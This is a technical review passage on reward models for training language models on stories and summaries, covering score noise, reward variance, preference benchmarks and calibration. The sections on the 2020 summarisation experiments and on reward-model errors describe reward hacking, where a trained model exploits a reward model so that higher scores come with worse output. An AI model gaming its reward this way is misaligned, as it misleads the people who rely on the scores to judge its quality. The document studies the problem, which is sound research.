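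The size of this loss depends strongly on the penalty strength, $\beta$. For a prompt that the starting model gets right half the time, the paper's formula with $\beta = 1$ gives a final pass rate of about 74% under the noisy verdicts and nearly 100% under perfect ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, both rates are above 99.9%. Since many trainers now use a weak penalty or none, the prediction of slower learning seems more relevant.

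Both analyses assume that every bad response to a prompt has the same chance of passing, which is unlikely to be true with a reward model. Suppose ornate bad stories pass 80% of the time and plain bad stories 10% of the time, and that two in seven bad stories are ornate. The FPR is then 0.3, as before. But training will mostly remove plain bad stories, so the FPR climbs towards 0.8. When it gets there, $J$ is zero and the model stops improving, although it still writes ornate bad stories. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation describes only the current direction of learning.

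### Noise in continuous scores

The standard deviation of the raw scores is a natural replacement for $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards. A trainer who used it wouldn't need a pass mark, so no response could be wrongly classed as a pass or a fail. Prompt offsets would also cancel out.

The trouble is that noise also spreads scores out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the noise is unrelated to quality, the variances add:

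$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

The scores for a group of equally good stories therefore still have a spread of $\tau$. For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on three prompts, each with a different spread in response quality.

| Spread of true quality | Spread of scores | Share of score variance due to noise | Noise in advantages without division | Noise in advantages with division |
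|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.12 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the trainer weights each prompt by the spread of its scores, the prompt from which the model can learn nothing gets 45% as much weight as the most informative one. Standard GRPO is worse because it divides by that spread, which gives all three prompts advantages of the same overall size. On the last prompt, dividing by the spread doubles the noise. If the noise there were 0.1, dividing would multiply it by ten, and the advantages would look the same.

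Li and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when scores are noisy and tightly clustered. Training runs with and without the division can test this.

For 0/1 rewards, the division is fairly harmless. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, shows that in groups of eight with mixed rewards, the divisor varies by a factor of only 1.51. The paper's own rewards were fractions, each the share of up to 40 people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. The paper describes this as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

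*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that receive a small extra reward for their predictions. When every attempt in a group fails at the main task, most of the remaining variation in reward can come from the extra one, and GRPO scales it up to full size. Making the extra reward ten times smaller would change little as long as it remained the main source of variation. On a creative prompt, a reward model's slight preference for longer stories could have the same effect when the stories are otherwise about equally good.

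Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put a limit on how informative a prompt can be. They define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the size of the true gradient for a prompt, divided by the typical error of the gradient estimated from $G$ rollouts. If RV is the variance of the observed rewards within a prompt and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

$$\text{SNR} \le \sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{RV}}}{\sigma}$$

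When the rewards vary little compared with the noise, the estimated gradient is mostly error. However, RV includes the noise variance, so RV is at least $\sigma^2$ and the bound is at least $\sqrt{G}$. For eight equally good stories, the bound is 2.8, while the true ratio is zero. The proof also works with the variance of quality in place of RV, because the noise averages out of the true gradient. This tighter bound is zero for equally good stories, but a trainer observes only RV and cannot tell from one set of scores how much of it comes from differences in quality.

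Updates made of pure noise still move the model away from its starting parameters over time, even though they favour no single direction. Wang and colleagues show that the expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of these updates.

Their remedy is to train at each step only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average peak success on four puzzle, navigation and mathematics tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. On the navigation task, the advantage disappeared once the researchers made the environment at least 80% random, because high variance no longer indicated a useful prompt.

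### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The argument so far gives reason to be suspicious of a large spread of scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small spread is also a problem, even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of learning also depends on the gaps between them, because policy-gradient training shifts probability according to how far each response scores above or below average. If all the likely responses score almost the same, each training step barely changes the model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average within-prompt reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth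 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which rules out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly.

They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong. The accurate reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the language model is likely to write. The inaccurate one ranks most responses badly but gives one good response a high score, which is enough to pull the language model towards it. They construct both reward models as extreme cases, and stress that accuracy still matters because inaccurate reward models are more prone to reward hacking.

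In their main experiment, the researchers used a reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five other reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing its scores without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. With all the rewards on a common scale, the compressed version had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The other five ranked the language model's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but they had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and raised true quality faster.

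After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, which was negative partly because the squeezed reward model was included. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, so the exact values mean little.

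High reward variance alone does not ensure that true quality improves. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. Reward variance depends on what the language model tends to write, so a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one model's stories may give nearly equal scores to another's.

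These experiments used RLOO, which compares each response with the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which undoes any uniform squeezing of a prompt's scores. This would help when an accurate reward model gives scores with small gaps between them, but would do the damage described above if the small gaps were mostly noise. Whether to divide depends on which case applies, and a trainer can't tell that from the scores alone.

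### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some wrong scores hardly affect what the model learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on the increase in true quality. In their simplest case, where responses share no features, training raises or lowers a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

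$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\bar r$ is the model's current average score.

- An error on a very unlikely response is harmless, since the rate is close to zero whatever the score.
- An error that leaves a response below the initial average is usually harmless, unless the response was one of the best. Training makes the response less likely either way.
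- Scoring a bad response above the best one is harmful, because it can lead to reward hacking.
- Giving a middling score to a common bad response is also harmful. The model can get stuck on it for a long time, even though better responses score higher.
- Giving a low score to a common but mediocre response can help, because it prevents the model from getting stuck there.

To illustrate the last result, suppose a model writes an excellent story with probability 1%, a dull but competent one with probability 10%, and bad ones otherwise, with true scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.80. The rate is a story's probability times its advantage, meaning its score minus the average. This is $0.01 \times 1.8 = 0.018$ for the excellent story and $0.10 \times 1.6 = 0.16$ for the dull one, so the dull story gains about nine times as fast. Once the model writes the dull story nearly always,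 the average is close to 0.8, the excellent story's advantage has shrunk to 0.2, and its probability is so low that it almost stops gaining. If the reward model had wrongly given the dull story −1, only the excellent one would have been above average.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved this way can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. The proof assumes that the responses share no features. When the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the first does not necessarily hold back the second. Dull and excellent stories surely share many features, including grammar and a coherent plot, so the benefit for creative writing may be much smaller than under the theorem's assumption.

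The researchers found the same trap with checkable instructions. They gave a model prompts with two constraints and awarded half a point for each one it met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, while a reward for meeting both could teach it both. Partial credit did no harm when the constraints were about equally hard. Rubrics that add up points for partial success might have the same weakness when some criteria are much easier than others.

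They also used the classification to build an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the language model's average. Across 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so picking a good reward model is still difficult.

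The analysis also covers only training on a single prompt, so it leaves out how errors affect the way training is divided between prompts. An error can be harmless for the update and still distort a difficulty weight. Suppose a group's average score is 1.2, the pass mark is 0, and a bad story gets 0.5 when it should have got −1. Training still discourages the story because its score is below average, but the story counts as a pass because its score is above 0. An error that helps the update can also distort the weight. If the reward model marks down dull but competent stories, the prompt appears harder than it is. A prompt offset has no effect on GRPO's advantages but can halve the weight.

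### How large the errors would have to be

The formulas show how much an error of a given size changes the weights, but not how large the errors are. In the bell-curve example, an offset of 0.3 standard deviations raises the apparent pass rate from 50% to 62% and lowers the weight by only 3%, while an offset of 1.5 standard deviations halves the weight. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both offsets, so only audits of real reward models can show which is more realistic.

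How well the spread of scores shows which prompts are informative depends on the noise in the reward model. If the standard deviation of quality among one model's stories is twice that of the noise, 20% of the variance in their scores is error, and the spread is a reasonable guide. The error share rises to 80% if the standard deviation of quality is half that of the noise. Estimating this share requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model. For stories, this means asking people, who also disagree with one another.

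## Benchmarks: how often reward models agree with people about stories and summaries

To test a reward model, researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, find out which one people prefer, and count how often the reward model gives that one the higher score. This accuracy, a measure of within-prompt agreement, would be 50% for random guessing. For creative writing, the averages in the studies below run from about 40% to 82%. The same type of reward model can do well on one benchmark and no better than chance on another. Accuracy depends heavily on whose preferences the benchmark records and on the reward model's training data.

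### LitBench: stories ranked by Reddit votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, took their preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise and others reply with stories. Readers vote for the stories they like. Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, because early stories have more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to win. The researchers therefore built their pairs in four steps:

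1. They kept stories with at least 10 votes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens.
2. They paired stories written for the same prompt, and dropped a pair if the loser had more than three quarters of the winner's votes.
3. They kept a pair only if the winner appeared later than the loser, so that a longer time on the page could not explain the win.
4. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced.

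This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years. Filtering mattered more than the quantity of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% on the test set. When trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no length correction, it reached 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

| Scorer | Accuracy on LitBench (%) |
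|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters), trained on LitBench | 78 |
| Generative reward model, verdict only, trained on LitBench | 78 |
| Generative reward model with written reasoning, trained on LitBench | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as judge | 58 |

A Llama model of the same size scores 58% as an untrained judge and 78% after training on the forum's votes. Sampling error on 2,480 pairs is less than two points either way, too small to explain the five-point lead over the best judge. But the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may well have closed the gap.

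The trained models partly learned the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. They also fitted a simple linear model to 32 automatically extracted story features, and it predicted the winner in 61% of held-out pairs. The feature with the largest weight was sustained first-person narration, which counted against a story. That looks more like a preference for one kind of story than a judgement of writing quality.

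The researchers then tested their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst for each prompt. 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 people judging each one. They chose the story the model had rated best in 56.4% of judgements and the one it had rated worst in 43.6%. The preprint, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), gave the split as 57% to 41% and reported that the best LLM judge performed at chance on these stories.

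This result matters more than the 78% to someone training a model, because a GRPO group also consists of machine-written stories for one prompt. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two typical stories in a group of eight. With only 40 pairs, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. The crowd workers may also have disagreed with one another, in which case some of the judgements against the reward model reflect differences in taste.

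### WritingPreferenceBench: pairs without obvious errors

The two texts in a LitBench pair can differ in any way, including grammar and coherence. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the better text when neither contains obvious mistakes. Twenty language models wrote five responses each to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, were factually inconsistent or ignored the prompt.

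Trained annotators then scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

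| Reward model | Output | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Single number | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Single number | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Single number | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Single number | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5 | 62.6 |
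| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Over the two languages, the four reward models that output a single number average 52.7%, 14 LLM judges average 53.9%, and three generative reward models average 64.6%. Ying and colleagues contrast the first two averages with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is one model's English score. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%.

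The average of 52.7% also needs careful interpretation. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far above chance for 1,200 pairs and level with the generative model twice its size. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so it shouldn't be expected to judge poetry well.

One row of the published table also looks wrong. The English results of AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average, the same standard deviation and the same scores in seven of the eight genres, differing only for functional documents (48.0 and 49.0). Two models with different sizes and training are unlikely to match so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Correcting it would not make the single-number models look much better. Even if the true English score for that row were 60%, the overall average would rise only to about 54%. But the error weakens the paper's claim that larger models do no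 better, because one of the two rows belongs to the largest reward model in the table.

Scores vary widely between genres. AceMath-7B got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, got 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rules of thumb for each genre and don't apply a general standard of good writing.

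Some of the swing must be sampling noise, though. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs and that 18.2% means two out of 11. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to noise, since 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. But they all judged the same pairs, apparently about 23, so a few unusual ones could have lowered all their scores.

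The responses are also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians (962 and 792) are closer. A scorer that favoured longer texts would probably beat chance, so length may account for part of the 81.8%.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark: judgements by expert writers

Expert edits provide another kind of label, with the revised version counted as better than the original. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had revised, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after revision. They trained reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested the models on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines 4,729 pairs from five existing datasets.

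Fein and colleagues later ran their best LitBench reward model on almost the same pairs, so the two specialised reward models can be compared directly.

| Test set | Pairs | Who wrote the texts | Trained on expert edits (%) | Trained on LitBench (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | One person, one AI | 99.8 | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | People and AI | 80.6 | 47.2 | 56.2 |
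| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI, with and without expert edits | 72.6 | 47.8 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | People only | 67.3 | 66.8 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena (crowd votes) | 1,959 | AI only | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.4 |

The LitBench reward model was trained on stories written by people. It matches the edit-trained reward model on the only test set where people wrote both texts, and it is at or near chance on the other four. The edit-trained model does well wherever experts supplied the labels, but it is at chance on crowd votes. A reward model used in training has to rank AI-written text, so a high score on human stories is weak evidence that it will be useful for training.

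Chakrabarty and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 74.3% for their best model. This is the unweighted average of the five results, so the set with 144 pairs counts as much as the one with 1,959. Weighting by the number of pairs gives 70.0%. Synthetic Mirror, where the human text is almost always the better one, also raises the average considerably. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scores 100% on that set without assessing quality. GPT-4o scores 7.5%, choosing the AI-written text more than nine times in ten.

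Another experiment was closer to training conditions. Language models drafted 100 texts, and a fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit, without using the scores. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the scores differed by more than one point on the ten-point scale. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% when it was more than three points. Small gaps therefore carry almost no information about which text is better, yet GRPO gives a group with only small gaps as much weight as any other.

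### Does written reasoning help?

On LitBench, a generative reward model did worse when it reasoned before giving its verdict, but the best result on WritingPreferenceBench came from a model that reasons first. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from very different comparisons.

Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models on the same story pairs with and without reasoning. The version with reasoning learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agrees with the votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge. This imitation may have lowered the reward model's accuracy towards that of GPT-4.1. When they compared model sizes, the versions with reasoning improved steadily with size and reached 74%, while those without it hardly changed.

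The ready-made reward models that Ying and colleagues compared differ in training data and starting model as well as in whether they reason. The three generative models all come from one project, RM-R1, and write out their reasoning, but the two with 7 billion parameters are 25 points apart in English, so something other than reasoning must matter a great deal. Reasoning did not help the LLM judges, for which they found a correlation of only 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy.

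The labels may also favour different approaches. When annotators score texts against a written rubric, a model can partly reconstruct their judgements by working through similar criteria. Reddit readers vote without a rubric, and some of their reactions, such as finding a joke funny, are hard to produce by argument. Also, people wrote the LitBench stories, whereas language models wrote the other benchmark's responses.

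Finally, the benchmarks' filters leave different clues that reward models can use. LitBench balances length but does not exclude clumsy grammar, which a reward model can learn to detect without reasoning. WritingPreferenceBench removes serious errors but leaves a difference in average length. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

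In the expert-edit experiments, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two paragraphs, and it averaged 57.6% on their benchmark. The average rose to 67.3% when the model was also trained to explain its choices, and to 70.2% when it was trained on explanations but gave only a verdict in the test. However, more than half of each gain comes from the set with 144 pairs. The highest-scoring reward model was much smaller and was trained without explanations.

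Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that the quality of the reasoning is what counts. Trainers usually reward a generative reward model for naming the response people preferred. With only two options, a critique full of mistakes still ends in the right verdict about half the time, and training then reinforces the mistakes. EnGRICH adds a second model that learns from 12,000 human critiques which points a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$, $u$ and $e$ of these, the critique's score is

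$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, leaves one out and gets one wrong has a score of $q = 6/9 \approx 0.67$. The reward is $1 + 0.5q$ if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, however good the critique is. With the right verdict, this critique would get a reward of 1.33.

| Model | LitBench (%) | LM Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1 | 58.9 |
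| CE-RM-4B | 57.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 62.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for verdicts only | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH | 65.7 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, no further training | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, rewarded for verdicts only | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Rewarding only the verdicts hardly changed accuracy on LitBench, even though 6,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came from LitBench's own training set. EnGRICH raised accuracy by two or three points on LitBench and nearly six on the crowd votes. Removing the score for critiques from the Gemma version brought its LitBench accuracy back down to 67.2%, so the improvement on stories seems to come from that score.

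The gains are modest. UltraRM-13B, an older reward model that outputs a single number, does as well on LitBench as the best EnGRICH model. Both score eight points below the reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 pairs from the same forum. For a trainer interested in a particular kind of writing, collecting preferences about it looks more promising than adding reasoning.

### Summaries: the OpenAI experiments of 2020

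Summarisation was one of the first tasks on which researchers trained language models with learned rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used OpenAI models that are now very old, so its accuracy figures are only of historical interest. But it measured human agreement unusually carefully and showed what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a reward model.

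"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss. It then used PPO to train language models to write summaries with high scores, subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from the smaller trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

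The labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and a human one, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model. After discussion, they agreed on about 95%.

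On news articles, which were not in the reward models' training data, the larger model (6.7 billion parameters) agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between labellers.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could detect factual errors. They swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries so that the summaries no longer matched the posts. The larger reward model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. It did less well when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people chose it 76.4% of the time.

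Swapped roles are a crude error, and a reward model trained on overall preferences will not always favour the more accurate summary, because people don't always prefer it. In one difficult case, a woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary said she doubted whether to try dresses on at all, which she had not said. The other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. A trainer who wants faithful summaries would therefore need a separate check for claims that the source does not support.

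### When a higher score meant a worse summary

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust a reward model by training a series of language models against an early version of it, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people's preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

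The most heavily trained model in this experiment reached a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two models behind the main results. Better scorers can be optimised further before quality falls. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, quality peaked later and higher with reward models than with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human summary.

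Over-optimisation is a particular problem for difficulty weights. Suppose the true quality of a model's summaries for a prompt peaks at step 100 and then declines, while the reward model's scores keep rising. If the trainer counts the summaries that score above a fixed pass mark, the pass rate will climb towards 100%. The prompt's weight will then shrink towards zero because the model appears to have mastered it, even though its summaries are getting worse. Trainers cannot use a benchmark to detect this in advance, because it contains the kinds of text that existed before training, not the new kinds that the model will produce during training.

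### The ceiling set by human disagreement

If people disagree about which of two summaries is better, no scorer can match every label. It is tempting to take the rate at which two people agree as the limit, but a reward model can do better than that. Suppose that in every pair a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular response. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

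A reward model that always gives the popular response the higher score matches a random person with probability $q$, which is larger than the rate at which two people agree. The OpenAI labellers agree with one another 72% of the time, so a perfect reward model could match about 83% of their labels ($q \approx 0.83$).

This is the most favourable case. Disagreement may instead be concentrated in certain pairs. If people were unanimous about 44% of the pairs and evenly split over the rest, they would also agree with each other 72% of the time, but no scorer could agree with them more often than that. The true limit lies between these extremes.

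In OpenAI's data, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with a researcher from 72% to 77%. If every pair were equally contentious, and researchers and labellers had the same tastes, agreement should rise to 78%. If people were always either unanimous or evenly split, it shouldn't rise at all. The observed rise is close to the first case, which suggests that the limit on agreement with a researcher was close to 83%.

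By the same calculation, the limit for the news summaries is somewhere between 67% and 79%. The reward model correctly predicted a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, about as well as another labeller could, but it may still have been 12 points short of what was possible.

Human disagreement cannot explain the results near 50% on WritingPreferenceBench. At least two of three trained annotators had to agree on each pair, and the gap in their scores was large: in English, preferred responses averaged 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, and rejected ones 1.6. LitBench is harder to assess. Each label combines many readers' votes, which averages out individual taste, but Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation also attract votes, so even a reward model that judged quality perfectly would get some pairs wrong.

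All these benchmarks also leave out close comparisons. LitBench requires a clear lead in votes, WritingPreferenceBench requires a gap of at least one point, and the OpenAI agreement rates exclude comparisons in which someone was indifferent.

People often find it hard to choose between two responses when the same model, or nearly the same one, wrote both. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Voters declared a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models and 44% of comparisons between two versions of the same model. When voters chose between two versions, their votes were more one-sided than expected from the models' overall ratings.

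The rollouts in a GRPO group are even more alike because one model writes them all. Many pairs in a group therefore probably have no clear winner. A reward model will still nearly always give the two texts in such a pair different scores, and GRPO will turn those differences into advantages. Accuracy on a benchmark of clear cases is therefore likely to overstate how well the reward model ranks a real group.

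### What accuracy on pairs means for difficulty weights

Accuracy can give a rough idea of how noisy the scores are. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true quality among the responses to one prompt. If both follow bell curves, the reward model orders a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of the variance in scores that comes from noise is $1 - \rho^2$.

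| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation with quality | Share of score variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.89 | 21% |
| 78% | 0.77 | 41% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 56% |
| 66% | 0.48 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 90% |

The best reward models on LitBench are 78% accurate. At that accuracy, the spread of scores within a group of responses would still be a tolerable guide to how much the responses differ in quality. Professional writers agreed with the edit-trained reward model 66% of the time, and at that rate about three quarters of the variance in scores would be noise.

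These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Disagreement among people lowers the measured accuracy, which makes the reward model look noisier than it is. Removing close calls raises the measured accuracy, which makes the model look less noisy than it is.

Even high accuracy does not show whether scores are comparable across prompts. Every benchmark in this section compares responses to the same prompt, so shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also does not measure calibration, since it depends only on which score is higher.

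Such offsets could arise from ordinary preferences between stories. For example, a reward model that has learned the Reddit readers' dislike of first-person narration will mark down first-person stories. When the prompt asks for a diary entry, every response is in the first person, so every score drops and the language model looks worse at diary entries than it is.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. They applied the same shift to the whole dataset, so any offset specific to an individual post remained.

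The reward models trained on expert edits are more likely to score responses to different prompts on a common scale. One version was trained only on the experts' scores from 1 to 10, with no comparisons, and still averaged 73.4% on the Writing Quality Benchmark. A loss on absolute scores penalises a reward model for scoring every response to a prompt too high, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not. But the benchmark can't show whether the model's scale holds across prompts, because it only compares responses to the same instruction.

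## Score audits: whether scores are calibrated and comparable across prompts

An audit tests what a reward model's scores mean, which benchmark accuracy cannot show. The auditor collects scores for a fixed set of responses and compares them with an external measure, such as people's choices or, in mathematics, true pass rates. The results are easy to misread because researchers use "calibration" for three different properties.

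### Three meanings of calibration

| Property | What has to match | Effect of adding 2 to every score for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference calibration | The stated probability that people prefer a response, and how often they do | None |
| Rank calibration | A response's score, and the share of other responses to the same prompt that it beats | None, once ranks replace the raw scores |
| Comparability across prompts | Equal scores, and equal quality, whatever the prompt | Destroys it |

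Difficulty weights need comparability across prompts. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, provide a convenient way to write this down. For each prompt $x$, let $h_x(r)$ be the probability that a response with score $r$ would pass a proper check. The pass rate is then the average of this probability over the responses the model writes:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h_x(r(x,y))\big]$$

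If the same curve $h$ held for every prompt, a trainer could estimate it once, perhaps from a few hundred human verdicts, and then calculate the pass rate on any prompt from scores alone. A prompt offset shifts the curve sideways, so the same score corresponds to different chances of passing on different prompts.

Dughmi and colleagues warn that the relationship may vary across prompts and domains, so a single calibration rule may not transfer. They test their own method on mathematics and code. It uses scores only to decide which answers to check first, so it cannot provide the check that stories lack.

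### Do stated probabilities match people's choices?

Two measures of preference calibration are standard. Both start from $N$ predictions, each with a stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if people agreed and 0 if they did not. The Brier score is the average squared error. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that came true:

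$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\big|$$

Suppose three reward models pick the same winners in 20 pairs of stories, but assign different probabilities to those picks. People agree with 7 of the first 10 picks and 6 of the last 10.

| Reward model | Stated for the first 10 | Stated for the other 10 | ECE | Brier score |
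|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.225 |
| C | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.228 |

A is overconfident on the first 10 pairs. C gives every pair the same probability and still gets a perfect ECE. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of ECE in *Know What You Don't Know*. B does get a slightly better Brier score than C here, but even B's score stays above zero because people disagree about the stories.

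Recent work has lowered these errors in several ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each whole score from 1 to 9. One version also learns from labels of bad, normal or good, which steer a response's score towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. The calibration test uses the same three tiers, so it seems to test calibration on the quality of single responses more than on preferences between two.

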